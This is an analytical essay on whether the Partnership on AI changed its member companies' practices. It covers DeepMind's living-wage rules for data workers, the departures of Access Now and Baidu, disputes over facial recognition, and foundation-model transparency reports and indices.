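The living wage rule proved hard to apply precisely. Some online platforms told DeepMind only which country a worker lived in, although living costs can vary greatly within a country. Without more precise data, researchers could use the national average, which might be too low for workers in expensive cities. Platforms also made it hard to talk to workers or rehire them.

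DeepMind confirmed the new rules on the day PAI published its case study. Paterson and Hawkins (2022), in *Best practices for data enrichment*, wrote that the changes had "enhanced the experience of the people involved" in the tasks, but gave no data on pay or complaints and quoted no workers. Jindal was more careful, writing that it was difficult to assess the effect on workers so soon and that PAI still hoped to hear from them. She added that PAI was "not positioned to audit" AI developers. Both accounts came from organisations that had helped to write the rules. They are convincing evidence that DeepMind changed its procedures, since inventing a review process would be risky when its own staff would know it did not exist, but they are much weaker evidence that workers became better off.

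Google later wrote in *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its main family of AI models, that its data collection followed DeepMind's practices, which it credited to PAI's white paper. It added that its contracts require vendors to pay data workers at least a local living wage. In what appears to be an earlier version, HackerNoon's *Gemini*, Google wrote of "ensuring" that all such workers receive that wage. The contractual wording is more exact, because Google can require a vendor to pay a wage without knowing whether the vendor does so.

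Reports about Google's contractors give some reason for doubt. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reported Bloomberg's finding that some people earned as little as $14 an hour reviewing answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. In April 2025, workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor for Gemini, demanded fairer pay and more job security, according to The Nation (2025). GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people that September after several had complained about pay differences, according to an Agence France-Presse article that the sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduced in *New Report by AFP*.

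None of this proves that Google broke the living wage rule. The Bard workers may not have come under DeepMind's policy, and people can earn a living wage and still object when colleagues earn more for the same job. But a worker could also earn a living wage for each paid hour and still not earn enough to live on, if waiting time is unpaid. In a survey of 160 American data workers by the union CWA, two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time.

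An auditor could test DeepMind's claim by comparing vendors' payrolls and workers' hours with the company's spreadsheet of local living wages. Such checks matter because pay across the industry is still opaque and often below the minimum wage in poorer countries, according to *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026).

### Where PAI has less to show

By 2017 PAI had added the goal of finding and fostering socially beneficial uses of AI, but it has produced little evidence of progress toward it. In 2024 it formed a committee on AI and philanthropy and held a forum for charitable foundations. Its timeline and its annual reports for 2024 and 2025 list no application that PAI helped to build or bring into use. There is similarly little evidence of progress on the first tenet, which is about benefiting as many people as possible. PAI's 2023 guidelines on shared prosperity address how workers can share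 in the gains from AI, but the timeline records only their publication.

PAI's record on educating and listening to the public is mixed. Its largest recent effort to educate the public is *Beyond the Code*, a branded series with BBC StoryWorks that explains AI to a general audience. The 15 films cover subjects such as heart transplants, flood protection and language technology. Most have titles that refer to a benefit, so the series appears to teach viewers more about AI's benefits than about the harms that PAI's reports describe. In 2024, PAI invited public comments on draft guidance for companies that hire data vendors, but its annual report does not describe any resulting changes.

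PAI has a better record on open research. Its main reports are free to read, and it has put templates from the DeepMind project online for any organisation to use. But the founders also promised an open licence, and at least one page of PAI's guidance, *Use Case* (2024), is marked "All Rights Reserved".

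## Whether member companies changed

DeepMind's rules for data work show that PAI could change one practice at one company. Access Now, a digital rights group that had been a partner for about a year, saw no such effect on member companies in general and resigned in October 2020.

### Why Access Now left

When Access Now announced that it had joined PAI, it wrote that it wanted to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It regarded ethical principles as only a first step towards binding safeguards and wanted a balance between business and civil society. On launch day, PAI's founders had ruled out sanctions, so Access Now had little reason to hope for enforcement.

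In its resignation letter, Access Now gave two reasons for leaving PAI. First, it had seen no evidence that PAI "changed the attitude of member companies" or led them to consult civil society systematically, and it saw "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" within PAI. Second, Access Now wanted red lines, meaning uses of AI that no safeguard could make acceptable, and an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It accepted that PAI, whose members held "radically differing views", would never take that position.

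The disagreement over a ban does not show whether the companies changed. If PAI had persuaded every member to test its facial recognition for racial bias, the companies would have behaved differently and Access Now would still have wanted a ban. The letter is useful testimony about PAI's influence because Access Now sat in the meetings, but it contains no examples. Access Now was also better placed to see how companies behaved towards civil society than what they decided internally. Its complaint that civil society's role was shrinking is hard to check. Nonprofits made up more than half of PAI's partners at the end of 2020, but that does not show who had the most say.

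Lyons, then in her last months as executive director, replied in an interview with VentureBeat (2020). She did not dispute that change had been slow. She said that PAI was a young nonprofit with only two years of programme work, and that nobody could rush a consensus among groups that disagreed so much. She expected to need more time to "really meaningfully move the needle", but hoped for results over the following year. She said that companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of PAI. For example, Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest overseen by PAI to build software that spots fake videos. She also believed that PAI's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but she declined to name the companies.

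The contest is weak evidence, because a company can enter one without changing a product or giving up a sale. The work on fairness might be better evidence, but nobody can check it without the names. Later events better support Lyons's request for more time. PAI was already holding workshops on data work in 2020, and DeepMind adopted the resulting guidelines two years later, after Access Now had left. Still, following those guidelines meant treating workers better, which is easier for a company to accept than having to stop selling a product.

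### Who else left and who stayed

Baidu, the Chinese search company, had left four months before Access Now. Baidu had joined in 2018 as PAI's first Chinese member, and in PAI's announcement Lyons called any discussion of AI's future without China "an incomplete conversation". *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (Knight, 2020) reports that Baidu cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressure. Lyons said Baidu hoped to return in 2021.

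Cost alone is not a very convincing explanation for Baidu's exit. Knight estimated that companies paid dues in the low to mid six figures, and Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion. Even $500,000 would have been about 0.003% of that, although a department under pressure to save money might still drop a membership it did not value. The other explanation is worsening relations between the United States and China. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, told Knight that "the whole issue of China and AI became a hot potato" after Baidu joined. But Knight also reported that American trade restrictions on Chinese AI firms had not yet affected Baidu. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, a short summary of Knight's article, says that "experts" thought these tensions mattered more than money, which is a firmer claim than anything Triolo said. Neither explanation has much to do with PAI's influence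 on its members, but the exit left PAI with no Chinese company.

Several rights groups, including the ACLU, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, were still members when Access Now resigned, even though they shared its concerns about facial recognition. VentureBeat noted that the ACLU, Amnesty and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported campaigns to ban the technology. In June 2021 Amnesty International (2021) and Human Rights Watch joined Access Now and more than 170 organisations in calling for a ban on uses of it that enable mass surveillance.

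The Partnership on AI's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020) quotes Amnesty researcher Anna Bacciarelli as saying that PAI's meetings had been "critical in furthering Amnesty's analysis" of the technology. A campaigning group can therefore gain from meeting the companies it criticises, even if they don't change.

### The charge that ethics was a substitute for law

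Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made a more fundamental criticism in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame argued that a government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that do little harm to profits, or restrict or ban it. Technology companies tend to accept the first two and oppose the third. On this view, the companies promoted "ethical AI" because it kept the discussion on principles and adjustments. Ochigame's example was facial recognition. San Francisco and three other cities had banned some or all uses of it in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that required tests for bias.

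Most of Ochigame's evidence about PAI concerns PAI's work on Senate Bill 10, the California law on pretrial risk assessment. In November 2018, PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for the state's Judicial Council, writing that there was "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and three colleagues objected. Their research had led them to oppose risk assessment tools altogether, and one colleague thought PAI's draft treated bias as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another wrote that universities and charities were giving PAI legitimacy although none of them had "any power in PAI".

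The group urged Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, to leave PAI. Ito complained to a hedge fund manager that "they water down stuff we try to say" about the tools, but the Media Lab stayed. Ochigame also described a January 2019 meeting at which Ito and Suleyman, PAI's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", and both said their original intentions had been nobler. Neither man responded to The Intercept's requests for comment.

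The staff's message about Senate Bill 10 is also relevant to the founders' promise not to lobby. Ochigame conceded that PAI's activities might not meet the legal threshold for lobbying. But PAI was trying to influence how California handled a law only seven months after Lyons told Congress that PAI was not a lobbying organisation.

PAI's best reply to the charge that its nonprofits had no power is that their objections changed the text it eventually published. After the criticism, PAI's staff added that many experts thought no court could justly detain a person on a score alone, without an individual hearing. The final report also criticized existing tools. Ochigame answered that this concession was easy to make, because none of the major companies in PAI sold pretrial tools. By contrast, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft all had business in facial recognition.

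### Facial recognition and the human rights tenet

Facial recognition tested the sixth tenet's promise to oppose human rights violations, because some of PAI's partners sold the technology while others wanted governments to ban it.

PAI held workshops on facial recognition from September 2019 to January 2020 and published the results in *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* (2020). The paper explains that the software converts each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. People set the threshold above which the system reports a possible match. A low threshold makes the police more likely to suspect the wrong person, and a high one makes them more likely to miss the person they are looking for. The paper also warns that a high score does not mean the system is certain, and includes questions for policymakers to ask.

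This was useful to anyone writing a law. Access Now welcomed the paper as "an important contribution to the debate" but called for red lines. PAI said that recommendations on the use of facial recognition were outside the paper's scope. It acknowledged that these systems could "amplify civil liberties and human rights concerns" but did not identify any use it opposed. Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact and was not always "in the best position to take a stance".

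PAI was willing to take a stance on PATTERN, the prison tool, in the same year. It may have stayed silent on facial recognition to avoid criticising the products of companies that funded it. Or its partners may have disagreed too much about facial recognition to agree on a statement, whereas no member had a product at stake in the prison dispute. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, but the practical result is the same. If PAI needs broad agreement before it speaks, a large member can keep it silent about a product by defending that product.

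Three of PAI's founding companies changed course on facial recognition in June 2020. IBM told Congress it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft announced a temporary halt to police sales. These decisions came during mass protests over racial justice. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, Isedua Oribhabor of Access Now attributed Amazon's move to years of pressure from civil society groups, investors and other advocates. Access Now was one of those groups, so it had an interest in that explanation, but the timing supports it. PAI had published a neutral guide to the technology in February and did not ask any of the three companies to stop any sales.

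PAI has also said little about its founders' military and surveillance contracts. Ochigame listed several that became public in 2018, including Google's work for the Pentagon on computer vision in combat zones, Microsoft's contract with the US immigration enforcement agency and IBM's video surveillance project with the New York police. PAI's anniversary timeline for that year records new working groups and a partner meeting, but no response to the disputes over these contracts. PAI's *Resource Library* lists 20 publications from September 2025 to October 2026, none with a title about military or surveillance uses of AI.

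The titles may not show everything PAI has done, since a general report could discuss these uses and PAI could raise objections in private. One of the 20 publications does examine some harms from members' products, in this case how AI companies handle suicide and self-harm. But PAI promised in one of its tenets to "oppose" abuses, and private objections alone would not fulfill that promise.

### What companies disclose

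Testimony and individual disputes cannot show whether companies became more open overall. PAI tried to measure part of this by checking what developers publish about the effects of their foundation models after release. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Pratt and Tanjaya, reviewed 12 developers as of November 2024, including Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It identified 18 activities, such as reporting energy use or summarising incidents, and rated how many developers carried out each of 17 of these activities.

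Only two of the 17 activities were done by more than half of the developers: disclosing resources for studying effects on society and describing how users could give feedback. Four activities were rated "medium". Eight were rated "low", meaning that at most three developers did them or that efforts were only partial. The remaining three were rated "none" because no developer did them, and these included systematically reporting incidents to an outside body. Pratt and Tanjaya did not assess the quality of what developers did, so even these results may be too favorable.

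The report found significant progress only where companies had a business reason for it, such as collecting feedback to train their models. It also said that governments "may need to develop rules" to make companies adopt the practices. That counts against the idea that PAI exists to keep regulation away, although disclosure rules are the kind of moderate regulation that Ochigame thought companies could accept. The report is also some evidence of PAI's independence, since it is unflattering to companies that pay dues. But it rated the developers as a group, so no single company received a bad score.

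PAI repeated the exercise in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), drawing on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the 13 developers, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. This time PAI divided four practices into 19 activities and rated the progress of "practice leaders" and everyone else separately.

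| Practice | Progress by leaders, 2025–2026 | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on how people use the models | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and violations of the rules for users | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

PAI rates the rest of the field on usage information as "Limited" in one table on its web page and "Moderate" in another. "Limited" fits better with its written finding that most developers often lag behind the leaders. Both ratings describe progress, and a company that used to publish nothing can make progress while still publishing little.

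According to PAI, the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. PAI also found that developers had published no research on the risks of "worker abuse and labor sourcing". That gap is notable because DeepMind had adopted its rules for data workers four years earlier, so Google could have published research on their effects by then.

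The main outside measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. They score companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of the finished model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reported that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the latest edition, from December 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Meta fell from 60 to 31, OpenAI lost 14 points, Google lost six and Amazon lost two.

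Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers replaced or tightened many indicators in 2025, which Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes as raising the bar. They also added four companies with low scores. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, still well below 58. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

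But some companies did disclose less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its main model, and that Google released the documentation for Gemini 2.5 late. As founders of PAI, both had committed to openness and to AI that people can understand.

PAI's finding of progress is compatible with the index because PAI compared 2025 with 2026 and looked only at what happens after a model's release, while the index also covers training data and computing power, where companies reveal very little. Both found that the public lacks good information about the models' effects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* (2025) likewise describes companies' own reporting as sparse and, on bias and environmental impact, declining. Developers interviewed for the paper often gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped to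 sell a product or satisfied a regulator.

### Why the scores cannot isolate PAI's effect

IBM and Meta both helped found PAI, yet they scored 64 points apart, so membership clearly did not produce a common standard of openness. It might still have made each company somewhat more open than it would otherwise have been. Neither study can rule that out, because the index began in 2023 and PAI's review in 2024, leaving no comparable scores from before the companies joined, and neither study compared partners with similar companies outside PAI.

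Even that comparison could mislead, because companies that already value openness may be more likely to join. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were much more transparent, which may help explain IBM's score. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than non-signatories. PAI contributed to that code, but so did many others, and the signatories may already have been more open.

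In 2024 the index's researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The researchers could therefore show their influence by connecting particular disclosures to their request. PAI can make a similar case for DeepMind's rules on data work, but it has few other examples with that much detail. Companies cooperated less a year later, which suggests that voluntary openness can decline quickly.

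Finlay, PAI's chief executive, acknowledged the shortage of evidence in July 2026: "The responsible AI field does not lack principles. What it lacks is proof" (Partnership on AI, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had already noted that the standard data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability did not exist.

PAI plans to respond with two projects. It will invite organisations to record their actions, progress and outcomes on its Global AI Progress Hub, which will open to the public in spring 2027. An annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will then assess whether those actions have produced results. PAI calls the report independent, and a working group that includes people from outside the partnership will guide its methods. But PAI leads both projects, and some of its partners are helping to fund them.

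The hub will depend on what organisations choose to submit, and they have little reason to submit their failures. Finlay wants the evidence to be "verified", but the announcement does not explain who will check it.
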